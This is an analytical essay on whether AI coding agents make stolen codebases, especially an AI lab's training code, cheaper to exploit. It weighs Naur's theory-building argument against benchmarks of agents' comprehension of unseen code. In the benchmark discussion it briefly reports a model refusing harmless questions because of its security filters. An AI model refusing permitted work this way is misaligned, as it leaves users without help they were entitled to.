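# Whether AI coding assistants lower the cost of exploiting stolen codebases

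## What a stolen codebase is worth without the people who wrote it

A codebase, or repository, is the source code of a software system together with its configuration, scripts, tests, documents and change history. Some large companies keep the code of nearly all their projects in one repository, called a monorepo, so a single theft can carry off most of what their programmers have written. Exploiting a stolen codebase means putting it to productive use, for example by training a model with it or running a service on it. (Searching the code for security flaws is a different activity: it serves attacks on the owner's live systems and needs no working copy.)

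The exploitation cost of stolen code is the labour, time and computing needed to turn it into a working system. Part of that cost comes from author-dependence, the degree to which code is useful only with help from the people who wrote or run it. Unlike a company that buys software, a thief usually can't ask the authors for help, but can now question a coding agent, a language model that searches files, edits code, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. If agents can answer these questions well enough in the authors' place, the exploitation cost has fallen. The stakes are probably highest for the codebase of a leading AI lab, which is also hard to exploit because the software has to train and serve models on many thousands of chips.

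### What a lab's code includes and what it leaves out

Leading labs keep their main repositories private, so any inventory of their code has to start from what they and others publish. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by researchers at some thirty universities and companies, traces model development from data curation through pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to evaluation. Each stage needs its own code. Data pipelines collect text, filter it and convert it into the units a model processes. Training code defines the network, splits the computation across chips and saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of a run in progress. Evaluation code measures what the model can do, and serving code runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Other internal tools launch jobs, track experiments and monitor machines.

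The French lab Mistral AI publishes a small part of such a codebase. Its public repositories include a library for running its models, another for preparing their input, and its own copies of open-source programs that schedule requests and manage cache memory. Some of a lab's code thus began as public software, so a thief gains little by stealing that part.

A stolen repository normally lacks the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the training data, because both are stored elsewhere. It also comes without the computing cluster, live internal services and staff. Much was missing from the code that leaked from the Russian search company Yandex in 2023. MediaPost's *Yandex Source Code Leaked, Racial Slurs Found In Document* reports that Arseniy Shestakov, a technology executive who went through the files, found mostly bare code, with prebuilt programs for only a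 few components, hardly any trained models and no change history. Yandex said that the code differed from the version its services used. BestHub's *What the Yandex Source Code Leak Reveals About Security Risks* cites Grigory Bakunov, a former senior system administrator, as saying that some services were outside the company's shared repository and that building the others took extensive internal tools and expertise. These are second-hand accounts of one leak at a search company, and a better-prepared thief might also take the change history, though not the cluster or the staff.

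Putting new hardware into service takes time even for a company that has the people who wrote its software. Mistral AI's timeline for its own computing service shows racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips arriving in July 2025, an early version of its software running on them in December, and production service starting in February 2026. Mistral was still developing the software during those seven months, whereas a thief would start with the software already written but without the people who wrote it.

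### Naur's argument

*Programming as Theory Building* (Peter Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. Naur called this knowledge a theory in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that someone who has it can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why each part is the way it is, and how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, written by group A. Group B set out to extend it for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. In several major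 cases, group B proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later programmers worked on the new compiler without group A, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

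Naur concluded from such cases that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers learn the theory by working closely with those who already have it, much as a music student learns an instrument from a teacher. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and argued that even with some outside knowledge the attempt is costly and may produce a theory that doesn't fit the program text. He advised a new team to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more and possibly less.

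By Naur's definition, a stolen codebase is already dead when the thief gets it, but a dead program can still run. The thief will have to change the code early, because the chips, network and internal services all differ from the ones it was written for. But group B did eventually get a working compiler, though the quality of its design suffered over the following decade. A thief who wants one good training run can tolerate ugly patches. Naur's evidence is also thin, consisting of a few cases from his own experience or that of people he knew. There is no comparison group, and all the cases concern human readers.

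Naur's theory is a strong form of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use in their work but have not written down. They could have written down some of it, such as which of two launch scripts still works. Other parts are hard to put into words, as when an experienced operator senses that a run is going wrong before being able to say why. Naur thought nobody could write down the essential part of a programmer's theory. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which presents a programming language for both people and agents, rests on the opposite premise, that well-composed prose conveys the theory of a program very effectively. The disagreement matters here because an agent might be able to reconstruct knowledge that somebody could have written down, either from traces in the code or by experiment.

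### Five tasks

Exploiting a stolen codebase consists of five tasks. In a hypothetical case, a competent newcomer has a full copy of the million-line repository that a lab uses to train language models on several thousand chips, but has nobody to ask about it.

1. Reading the code, that is, working out what each part does and how the parts connect. The repository contains two programs for loading training data, and a configuration file picks one when a run starts. The newcomer would have asked an author: "Which of these did the last big run use?"
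2. Rebuilding its environment: the compilers, libraries, drivers and services without which nothing starts. The build stops when it tries to download a modified communication library from a server inside the lab. "What did you change in that library, and will the public version do?"
3. Porting it, which means making it work in another language, on other hardware or in another computing environment. The number 8 appears in dozens of places. "Is this eight because eight chips share a fast link in each of your machines, or does the model itself need it?"
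4. Debugging it. The ported code runs, but after a day the training loss, a measure of the model's error, is slightly higher than in an old log. "Is that a bug, or do runs just vary this much?"
5. Operating the result. Two weeks into the run the loss jumps, on a night when several machines have also failed. "Do you go back to an earlier checkpoint or wait it out?"

These questions have to be answered in different ways. A log or a saved configuration file may show which loader the lab used. The newcomer can try the public library and see whether the build succeeds. Finding out what the eight means takes an experiment, though perhaps a small one. The best guide to the higher loss and the sudden jump is a memory of earlier runs at the same scale, and anyone without that memory has to experiment on thousands of chips at a time. So author-dependence could fall a long way for reading and rebuilding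 the code but hardly at all for operating it.

### How a coding agent works on a repository

*AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents as systems that plan, use tools such as compilers, debuggers and version control, and adapt to feedback. The language model inside an agent produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the commands the model writes and adds their output to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

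To work out what the number 8 from the earlier example means, the agent searches the repository for it, opens the files where it appears and reads the surrounding code. Several of these files handle communication within one machine, so the agent guesses that the 8 is a number of chips. To check, it writes a short script that trains a tiny model on four chips, with a 4 in place of the 8. If the script crashes, the error message usually shows which file to read next. If it finishes, the agent runs the test suite, the programs that check whether code behaves as intended, and moves on to the next place the number appears.

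Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, calls a throwaway script a probe. In the cycle he describes, a developer, human or machine, runs a probe to answer a question, writes the finding into lasting code, then verifies that code and revises it when a check fails. In one of his examples, an agent automating the messaging service Telegram created a channel, printed the service's response, and wrote a program to extract the new channel's identifier from a response of that shape. In a collection of 29,260 recorded agent runs, about a quarter of the lines of code that agents wrote were in probes. Probes are the main way an agent can make up for an absent author, because they let it find out by experiment what nobody told it. But the agent must be able to run the experiment, and a probe on four chips won't reveal a fault that appears only on four thousand.

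Agents also do a lot of reading. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, classified the tool calls of six agents on thousands of artificial programming tasks. Edits made up 36% of the calls, reading 22%, analysis of how the code behaves 14%, searching 11% and testing 8%. More than two thirds of the reading calls came before the first edit.

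During that reading, an agent gets no outside signal that it has read enough. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) records 408 runs in which agents explored six real repositories without changing anything. An agent doing this has to choose where to look, which evidence to trust and when to stop, without test results to guide it. A person who knows the system can catch an agent that stopped too early. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes doing this all day: about 80% of what the agents produce conflicts with Goedecke's understanding of the system, and only about 10% ends up in finished work. These are one engineer's rough estimates, and newer agents may need less correction. But a thief starts without that understanding and must either build it or rely on tests.

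### Why a long context window is not enough

If a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, were long enough for a whole repository, an agent could in principle read everything instead of searching. Balepur and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave eight models complete programs in the prompt, without tools, and asked for a rewritten version. Accuracy fell as the tasks grew. Agents with tools stayed near-perfect on most of the same tasks because they wrote small scripts to trace the code. On the larger tasks, except those that piled up instructions, the small model GPT-5.4 Mini with tools did better than the stronger GPT-5.5 without them. Both had access to all the relevant text, so the difference came from the tools.

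The same researchers then built a task that resists such scripts. An agent received two blocks of code that computed nearly the same thing in different ways, and had to move everything they shared into a common part. Accuracy dropped as the blocks grew from 5 lines to 200, which is still far smaller than any current context window. The merged code still behaved correctly in over 90% of cases. The agents failed mostly because they had not found the few lines that differed, and so left shared logic duplicated. Group B's compiler patches showed much the same failure to notice existing structure. A thief who only needs the code to run could tolerate this weakness. The agents also did much better when the two blocks used the same variable names, and source code, unlike a compiled program, normally comes with its original names.

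*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested how well models map the dependencies between files when they explore a codebase and when they receive all of it at once. The codebases were artificial, with about thirty files each. One model drew a better map when it chose which files to open, within a budget of 20 actions; another did better when it received every file at once. Roughly a third of the dependencies did not appear in the statements that import one file into another. Some ran through a configuration file that lists which modules to load, as with the two data loaders in the imagined repository. The results are preliminary, from single runs, and several of the models are already old, but they suggest that fitting the files into the context window and understanding how they connect are separate abilities.

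Goedecke thinks Naur overstated how hard it is to recover a theory from code, and points to logs in which agents make many guesses about a system, then test and correct them. But an agent loses what it has worked out when the session ends, and the next session starts from nothing unless somebody has saved notes. Partly for this reason, programmers now keep instruction files for agents in their repositories, and anyone who copies the repository gets those files too.

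## Three answers and the argument for each

No published work seems to argue the whole question of whether coding agents make stolen code cheaper to exploit, but many writers address parts of it. Security researchers study how AI labs lose their secrets, programmers argue over whether a language model can have a theory in Naur's sense, and lawyers advise companies whose software has become easy to imitate. Their remarks support three views. On the stand-in view, agents take the place of the original programmers, who are absent. On the judgement view, agents leave the main obstacle in place, because that obstacle was never reading the code. On the cheap-software view, AI makes new software so cheap that stolen code matters less. The numbered arguments are reconstructions. None of these writers sets out the premises in this form, and most of them had lawful owners in mind.

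### The stand-in view: agents take the authors' place

The closest thing to a statement of this view is a tutorial from GitHub, the code-hosting company, for programmers who have to change code they don't know. They would normally ask a more experienced colleague who knows how the code fits together. If that colleague is busy or has left, GitHub suggests asking its agent, Copilot CLI, which can draw on the code and its change history. The history may show when somebody added a module and why, and a quick test can confirm what a function returns. GitHub tells readers to trust the code over the documentation, which may be out of date, and to ask the agent which file each answer came from.

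A thief is in much the same position as a programmer who has inherited a service from a team that no longer exists. The argument then runs:

1. A newcomer needs the authors of a codebase mainly as people to ask. The questions are about where things are, how the parts connect, why somebody wrote a part in an odd way, and what will break if it changes.
2. A patient investigator can answer most of these questions from the code, its change history and small experiments.
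3. A coding agent can do the investigating, and a thief can put as many questions to it as the budget allows.
4. Competent engineers can settle whatever is left at modest cost.
5. So a thief with an agent needs the authors much less, and the exploitation cost of stolen code has fallen a long way.

Premise 2 contradicts Naur. *Holding A Theory*, an essay that partly disagrees with him, describes a programmer's theory, as Naur saw it, as property that nobody could expropriate. If that is right, a thief gets only the files, without the theory. The stand-in view has to hold that the files contain enough traces of the theory for somebody else to rebuild it or make a working substitute. Goedecke, who often races agents to find a bug and sometimes loses, refuses to believe that anything can debug a million-line codebase without building a theory of it. Goedecke sees no practical difference between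 a real theory and a synthetic equivalent, provided the agent's answers are right, but is less confident about unusual programs. Agents do well on common kinds, such as web services that store and fetch records, because their training data contains so many of them. Software that trains a model on thousands of chips is much rarer, although parts of it started out as public code.

Anthropic, which sells such an agent, provides testimony for premise 3. Its *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes the agent navigating code as an engineer would, and reports that customers use it on monorepos of several million lines. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, cites the security adviser Erik Avakian on an incident in which outside researchers reached OpenAI's internal monorepo. Avakian said that agents can move through a codebase much faster than a human attacker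 working out by hand where the important code, dependencies and configurations are.

A thief benefits from being able to question an agent repeatedly. A human author has other work to do, and a newcomer soon feels awkward about asking the same thing a third time. GitHub recommends asking the agent similar questions from different angles to catch misunderstandings. If an agent's mistakes are partly random, repeated questions and quick tests will expose many of them, so a thief can make up for unreliable answers by asking more questions. But this doesn't work where the files hold no answer, because every reply is then a guess. There is also a limit to how many questions a thief can usefully ask in one session. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of its agent, warns that the context window fills up fast and that performance degrades as it fills. A long investigation therefore has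 to run over many sessions, with saved notes to link them.

The fourth premise, that the questions an agent can't answer are cheap to settle, is the most open to doubt. Reading code shows what it does but often not what it is supposed to do, and GitHub thinks human experts are most valuable for questions about the latter. It says that the agent "doesn't replace human SMEs" (subject matter experts) and advises checking anything important with a person. It also suggests using the change history to find out which colleague to ask, but that doesn't help a thief. An agent might answer 95 out of 100 questions in an afternoon, and the other five could still cost more than all the rest if each took a training run on thousands of chips to settle. The share of questions an agent can answer is therefore a poor guide to the share of the cost it removes.

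### The judgement view: reading was never the main limit

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the former OpenAI researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the main objection to the idea that a stolen codebase is enough. Aschenbrenner had said that stealing a lab's algorithms was extremely easy. Patel asked what exactly the thief would be copying, and said that if progress depends on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford, a leading researcher at OpenAI, "that's not going to be just in the code". Export controls would also leave a Chinese thief with somewhat different hardware, so the thief would face different trade-offs and have to rewrite code.

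Neither of them was talking about coding agents, which could do far less in 2024, so the steps about agents are an addition:

1. Good engineers could always read unfamiliar code, given enough time. Reading delayed a thief, but other things decided whether the code was of any use.
2. To train or serve a frontier model with stolen code, a thief also has to judge how large runs are going, fit the software to different hardware, and fill in context that the files leave out.
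3. People acquire this judgement by running such systems, and they write down little of it.
4. An agent can't supply the judgement from its own training, and a thief can't get it quickly from new staff or from experiments.
5. So agents remove a small part of the exploitation cost and leave the large part standing.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the best support for premise 2 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They examine the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. This know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a thief who steals the repository gets only part of it. They also point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to somebody with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief who lacks these might still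 sell the recipe to somebody who has them.

Companies that sell agents have also noticed the problem of missing context. According to Anthropic, its agent works best when it starts with enough context to know where to look, so the results depend partly on how well a team has prepared its repository. Knowledge of what works stays "tribal" unless somebody collects and shares it. In Anthropic's *Onboarding Claude Code like a new developer*, a developer who has spent 17 years introducing newcomers to a codebase warns that the agent can't learn anything unless somebody records the context for it. This advice is for owners, who can ask a colleague and write down the answer. A thief gets whatever context the owners recorded but can't get the rest from them.

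Military technology offers a precedent. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to the British Dreadnought, with present-day China, which was struggling to match American jet fighters. They argue that technology has become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, summarises their thesis as saying that complexity has greatly reduced the advantage gained from industrial espionage. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, print a response to the thesis together with the Gillis' answer. The analogy with code is limited, because somebody who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to make the engine, whereas a copy of a program is as good as the original. The precedent applies only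 to what a code thief still has to build, which is everything around the program.

Some programmers reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a language model can't have a theory of a program at all. *Programming as Theory Building (and What 2026 Might Demand)* (2025) asks whether agents can build Naur's kind of theory and answers "Not really", arguing that words such as "know" and "reason" are a human projection onto these systems. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, makes the fuller case using an analogy of Ryle's. A farmer digs and hauls gravel to make a path, and can then stroll along it. Building a theory is like the digging, and having one is like the strolling. Dave argues that a language model only takes in text left behind by people who did the digging, so its apparent grasp of a program is an illusion. Agents could replace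 programmers only if they could build theories in Ryle's sense or if Naur were wrong about programming, and Dave bets against both.

This argument supports the judgement view less well than Patel's does. It fits a model that only reads, but an agent that writes a script to test a guess, sees it fail and tries another is doing some investigating of its own. A thief also needs only a training run that works, whether or not the agent's understanding is genuine. Patel's objection holds even if agents understand everything in the files, because it concerns what the files leave out.

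Premise 4 is the doubtful one. In his reply to Patel, Aschenbrenner divided a lab's knowledge into layers. The top layer is the basic approach, which is quick to explain. The next is the many details that matter, and the bottom is the large-scale engineering that makes big training runs work. Aschenbrenner conceded that this engineering was more like tacit knowledge, but he called it "engineering schlep" (tedious work) and expected China to figure it out. When Patel asked why a rival could work out the engineering but not the new algorithms, Aschenbrenner began his answer with "I don't know". The exchange settles little, but it does show that whether premise 4 holds depends on who the thief is. A lab that already trains large models employs people who have much of the missing judgement, so the stolen code may be the only thing it lacks, whereas a criminal gang would have to start from nothing.

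### The cheap-software view: stolen code matters less

The other two views concern only the cost of exploiting stolen code. Whether the theft was worthwhile also depends on the replacement cost, which is the labour, time and computing needed to build an equivalent system without it.

1. Stealing a codebase saves the thief, at most, its replacement cost minus its exploitation cost.
2. Agents have made software much cheaper to write, and have thereby lowered the replacement cost of ordinary code.
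3. Most of any codebase is ordinary code.
4. The rest gives only a brief advantage, because competitors soon work it out for themselves, or else the real value lies outside the repository.
5. So a stolen codebase saves a thief less than it used to, and the theft of code matters less.

Lawyers and consultants come closest to holding this view, though they are advising companies on what to protect and say little about theft. *When Code Writes Itself*, which Tsang, Rajiv Patel and Hayes wrote for clients of the law firm Fenwick, argues that agents are driving down the cost of functional software. A competitor can look at what a product does and have agents write different code that does the same. Trade secret law, which protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential, doesn't forbid this. A software secret therefore tends to give a shorter advantage than a secret like the ingredients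 of Coca-Cola.

The software consultant Stephan Schwab (2026), in *What AI Changed About Software IP*, goes further and argues that ordinary code never gave much of an advantage, and that AI has only made this harder to deny. A system that would take months to rebuild does not necessarily put its owner months ahead of competitors, because most of that time may have gone into checking input, connecting a database to other programs, and writing routine business rules.

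Premise 4 has some support from people who write about AI labs. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies don't have all that much valuable secret know-how. Its evidence is that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. In 2024 RAND called a model's weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work, and labs normally store weights outside the repository.

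Companies' conduct suggests that they disagree about how much the harness, the code around a model, is worth. OpenAI deliberately published the code of its Codex command-line agent, while the code of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked by accident. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* interprets OpenAI's decision as a bet that the advantage lies elsewhere, for example in the model. TechCentral.ie concluded from the leak that much of the value is now in the harness. According to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, a programmer soon ported the leaked code to Python with the help of OpenAI's agent. Supporters of both the stand-in view and the cheap-software view can cite this port as evidence.

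Those two views are compatible, because one is about how much work it takes to exploit stolen code and the other is about how much work theft saves compared with building the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system takes 100 months of engineering to build and 60 months to exploit once stolen, so theft saves 40 months. If agents cut building to 20 months and exploitation to 5, the stolen code takes a twelfth as much work to exploit, but theft saves only 15 months, so the code is less worth stealing.

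For a leading AI lab, premise 4 looks like the weak point. The same lawyers who expect software secrets to be short-lived say that company-specific code can still be a valuable secret. Schwab's list of what deserves protection includes novel methods tied to proprietary data and evaluation suites that record scarce expert judgement. A lab's repository is likely to contain both. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), estimates that stolen algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. The chapter attributes the strength of open models to labs' past practice of publishing nearly everything, and predicts that open models will fall further behind now that labs have stopped. Redwood Research's observation about open-weight models counts against that prediction so far.

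The more serious problem with premise 4 is that a result can be easy to write down but hard to discover. Aschenbrenner's example comes from the Second World War. German physicists measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. Enrico Fermi had the correct measurement in America but kept it secret, and the German project turned to heavy water, which proved a dead end. That secret was a single result, and a training repository may hold many like it, such as a setting that takes a second to type but took weeks of experiments to choose. Those experiments would still be expensive even with agents that write code cheaply.

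*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, treats the secrets as very small. Dean defines the security of a lab's algorithms by whether an attacker can get a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month, a few pages of code or plain language. Dean estimates that about a thousand employees of the leading American company have fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably write them out from memory. If that is right, nearly all of the repository is ordinary, as Schwab would expect, but the theft could still be disastrous for the lab. A thief might then need an agent mainly to find those few pages among millions of lines, since a good engineer could understand them without much difficulty.

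Such secrets vary widely in how long they stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years, and that some methods work on many kinds of model and hardware while others don't transfer. They consider certain insights strategically more valuable than any single model, because a better training method can improve several generations of models. This counts against the general claim that the unusual part of a codebase loses its value quickly.

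### Where the views part

The judgement view and the cheap-software view are harder to combine than they may seem. If agents can't supply the judgement that large training runs need, an honest competitor building an equivalent system can't get it from them either, so the replacement cost stays high and code that records some of a lab's hard-won choices is still worth stealing. If agents can supply it, the judgement view fails, and the cost of exploiting stolen code and the cost of replacing it may both fall. The conflict hardly arises for ordinary business software, because nobody needs rare judgement to run it.

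The disagreement comes down to seven questions of fact.

1. How accurately can an agent answer questions about a large codebase that it has never seen, including questions about why the code is the way it is? The stand-in view needs good answers to both kinds, and the judgement view can grant them.
2. Do people who use agents get useful work done in unfamiliar code sooner than people who don't? An agent might answer well and still save little time, if checking its answers takes as long as reading the code.
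3. Can agents port a large codebase to different hardware and a different computing environment, and how much does their success depend on a good test suite? Patel assumed that different hardware would be a serious obstacle. If porting has become cheap, the judgement view loses one of its supports.
4. How much of the judgement needed to train and serve frontier models can an agent supply, and how much does a thief still have to buy with experienced staff or time on a large cluster? The judgement view stands or falls with this.
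5. How much of that judgement do labs now record in their repositories? Notes and instructions written for agents could put on file what used to be only in people's heads.
6. Which thieves already have the staff, the chips and access to capable agents? The same codebase could be nearly useless to one thief and worth years of work to another.
7. Has the replacement cost fallen faster than the exploitation cost, and for which parts of a codebase? The cheap-software view needs this to hold for the parts that only a leading lab has, where much of the cost is in experiments and not in writing code.

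## How well AI models understand a large codebase they have not seen

Most tests of coding agents involve fixing bugs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RepoProbe* that an agent can do this without understanding the rest of the repository, because a bug report often contains an error message or file name that leads to the fault. They instead took their questions from GitHub's discussion pages, where users ask a project's developers how it works and why it behaves as it does. Someone who had stolen a codebase would want answers to similar questions.

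Other studies have tested comprehension differently. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses questions and answers about lesser-known Python projects. An agent drafted them, and human annotators worked out the answers independently and corrected the drafts. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces StackRepoQA, a dataset built from questions that programmers had asked about Java projects on Stack Overflow. *Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead gives an agent a repository and one command. The agent has to write a single file that produces the same output for that command as the whole codebase. The file should contain only code from the repository, and only what the command needs.

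For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI had professional engineers write questions that an agent can answer properly only by running the software. Scale Labs' leaderboard of the same name adds results for newer models.

| Test | Material | Grading | Best score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoProbe, Yang and colleagues | 500 questions on 50 repositories in 15 languages | A model applies a weighted checklist | 62.7% (GPT-5.2) | 20, up to early 2026 |
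| SWE-QA-Pro, Lyu and colleagues | 260 questions on 26 Python repositories | A model gives five marks out of ten | 40.7 out of 50 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 11, up to late 2025 |
| StackRepoQA, Alebachew and colleagues | 1,318 questions on 134 Java projects, of which the experiments used 482 | Models give a mark from 1 to 10 | 6.95 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2, from 2024 |
| Gistify, Lee and colleagues | About 25 commands for each of five Python repositories | The file runs and gives the same output, or fails | 61.3% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 4, from 2025 |
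| SWE Atlas questions, Scale Labs | 124 questions on 11 repositories in four languages | A model checks the answer against an expert's list, and every item must pass | 63.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 22, up to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |

### What the scores measure

Three of the best scores are close to 60%, but they aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks grade answers differently. RepoProbe gives partial credit, with up to nine points per answer for technical facts and one for clarity. Even the model with the most perfect answers, Claude Opus 4.6, got full marks on only 27.5% of the questions. GPT-5.2 earned 85% of the points for clarity but 60% of the points for facts, so a well-written answer can still be wrong. Relevance and clarity also inflate the SWE-QA-Pro total, because they supply two of its five marks. For correctness alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7.3 out of ten. SWE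 Atlas is much stricter, because an answer fails if it misses one of roughly ten items.

None of these tests includes a score for competent people new to the codebase. That would be the most useful comparison, because a thief without an agent would have to rely on such people. An agent's score of 60% might be far below theirs or well above it.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the low-scoring answers of three leading models by cause of failure. On average, the agent had found the right code but misread it in 33% of the failures. It gave vague or incomplete details in 28%, failed to find the relevant files in 19% and referred to things that don't exist in 4%. In the other 16%, it proposed changes to the code instead of working out how the existing code behaved, an error Yang and colleagues call edit bias.

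Their example of edit bias comes from adk-python, a toolkit for building agents. A user asked whether the developers could add a setting for where the program saves its logs, because it crashed on Windows when it tried to create a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) without the necessary privilege. GPT-5.2 explained at length how to add the setting, which would not have fixed the crash. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it. Someone who knows a system can often see that a newcomer has asked the wrong question, and a thief's agent has to do the same without being told the real problem.

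### One question, step by step

Raghavendra and colleagues describe the question of why SimpleLogin, an open-source email-forwarding service that hides users' real addresses, sometimes sends an incoming reply to the wrong user.

The agent has to find the code that handles replies and follow it into the database. The program looks up the reply address in a table of contacts, and the contact it finds determines which user gets the message. The database allows two contacts to have the same reply address, in which case the lookup returns the first match. An agent can learn all this by reading the code, but the expert's checklist also requires it to run the program, follow several replies to one address as they reach different users, and show what happens to a reply that matches no contact.

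Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause but sent only one test reply, which isn't enough to show the routing change, and met two thirds. GPT-5.4 started a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and recorded which contact, user and mailbox each one reached. When it deleted one of the contacts, a reply went to a different user, which reproduced the fault. It still failed the task because it never tried an address with no matching contact.

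GPT-5.4's answer would have been good enough for somebody who only wanted to repair the routing, so strict grading understates how useful these answers are. The omission still matters, because someone who wrote the code would probably have mentioned the missing case, and a newcomer reading the answer would not know it was missing.

All three models are now out of date. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 33% of the questions, Opus 4.7 40%, Opus 4.8 57% and Opus 5 63%, using the same harness. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 60%, which is within the margin of error of Opus 5. RepoProbe, SWE-QA-Pro, StackRepoQA and Gistify all predate these models and probably understate what a current agent can do. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.4 scored two points below GPT-5.2 on RepoProbe. Low scores don't always reflect poor comprehension either, as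 Claude Fable 5 got only 39% on SWE Atlas partly because its security filters made it refuse harmless questions.

A thief who asked an agent the same question again would expose some of its wrong answers, but the agent would give many others every time. Across all the SWE Atlas tasks, which include writing tests and restructuring code, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43% of single attempts, and it succeeded on all three attempts at 29% of the tasks. The second figure would have been about 8% if all the tasks were equally hard and every failure were bad luck, and 43% if luck played no part.

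### Memory or understanding

Public repositories are often in a model's training data, along with forum posts that explain them, but a stolen private repository normally isn't. If models score well on public code because they remember it, their scores are weak evidence of what a thief could learn from a lab's code.

Alebachew and colleagues found clear signs that the models were answering from memory. They put the StackRepoQA questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o without showing them any code, and they still averaged 6.7 and 6.9 out of ten. Some answers repeated the accepted Stack Overflow answer almost word for word. Both models did worse on questions posted after their training data ended, with Claude's average falling from 6.6 to 5.4 and GPT-4o's from 7.0 to 6.0. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since newer questions may also be harder. But when the researchers gave Claude search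 tools for the repository and told it to ignore what it already knew, it did worse than from memory alone. These were 2024 models with simple search tools, and they couldn't run the code.

Lyu and colleagues tried to remove the effect of memory by putting their draft questions to three models without the code and dropping the ones the models answered well. On the remaining questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.3 out of ten for correctness without the code and 7.3 when it could explore the repository. The 3.3 is low partly by design, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models used to filter the questions. The 7.3 is more informative, because the model must have got most of those answers from the code. A thief needs an agent that can work from the code in this way, although the projects in the test were still public.

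The other tests rule out memorisation less completely. The RepoProbe projects all started in 2024 or later, but many of the models were trained after that. The SWE Atlas questions are new, so no model can have memorised the answers, but the code is public. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark that takes a similar approach, with 113 newly written programming tasks whose solutions never entered the public repositories.

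### Scores on private code

A more direct check is to test models on code that has never been public. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) contains 1,865 programming tasks from 41 repositories, 18 of which belong to startups that agreed to share their private code. An agent has to fix or extend the software, so the benchmark tests comprehension only indirectly, but the tasks are large enough to require some understanding of the code. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports an average solution of 107 lines across four files, compared with 12 lines in one file for typical older benchmarks.

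Scale Labs reports separate scores for 731 public tasks and 276 tasks on the startups' code. The first two rows below come from Scale AI's 2025 *SWE-Bench Pro* results. Wombatech lists the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scores as of June 2026, and the software vendor Morph gives the more recent scores for the model Muse Spark 1.1.

| Model | Public code | Private code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
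| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% |

Every model scored lower on private code. This could be because the models had memorized some of the public code, because the private tasks are harder, or both. The drop varies too much between models to reliably predict how much worse a model will do on unseen code. Opus 4.5's score fell by half, while Opus 4.6's fell so little that, with only 276 private tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Some of the variation may come from how Scale ran the tests. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks in 2025, but 41.8% on the June 2026 leaderboard, which used a different set-up.

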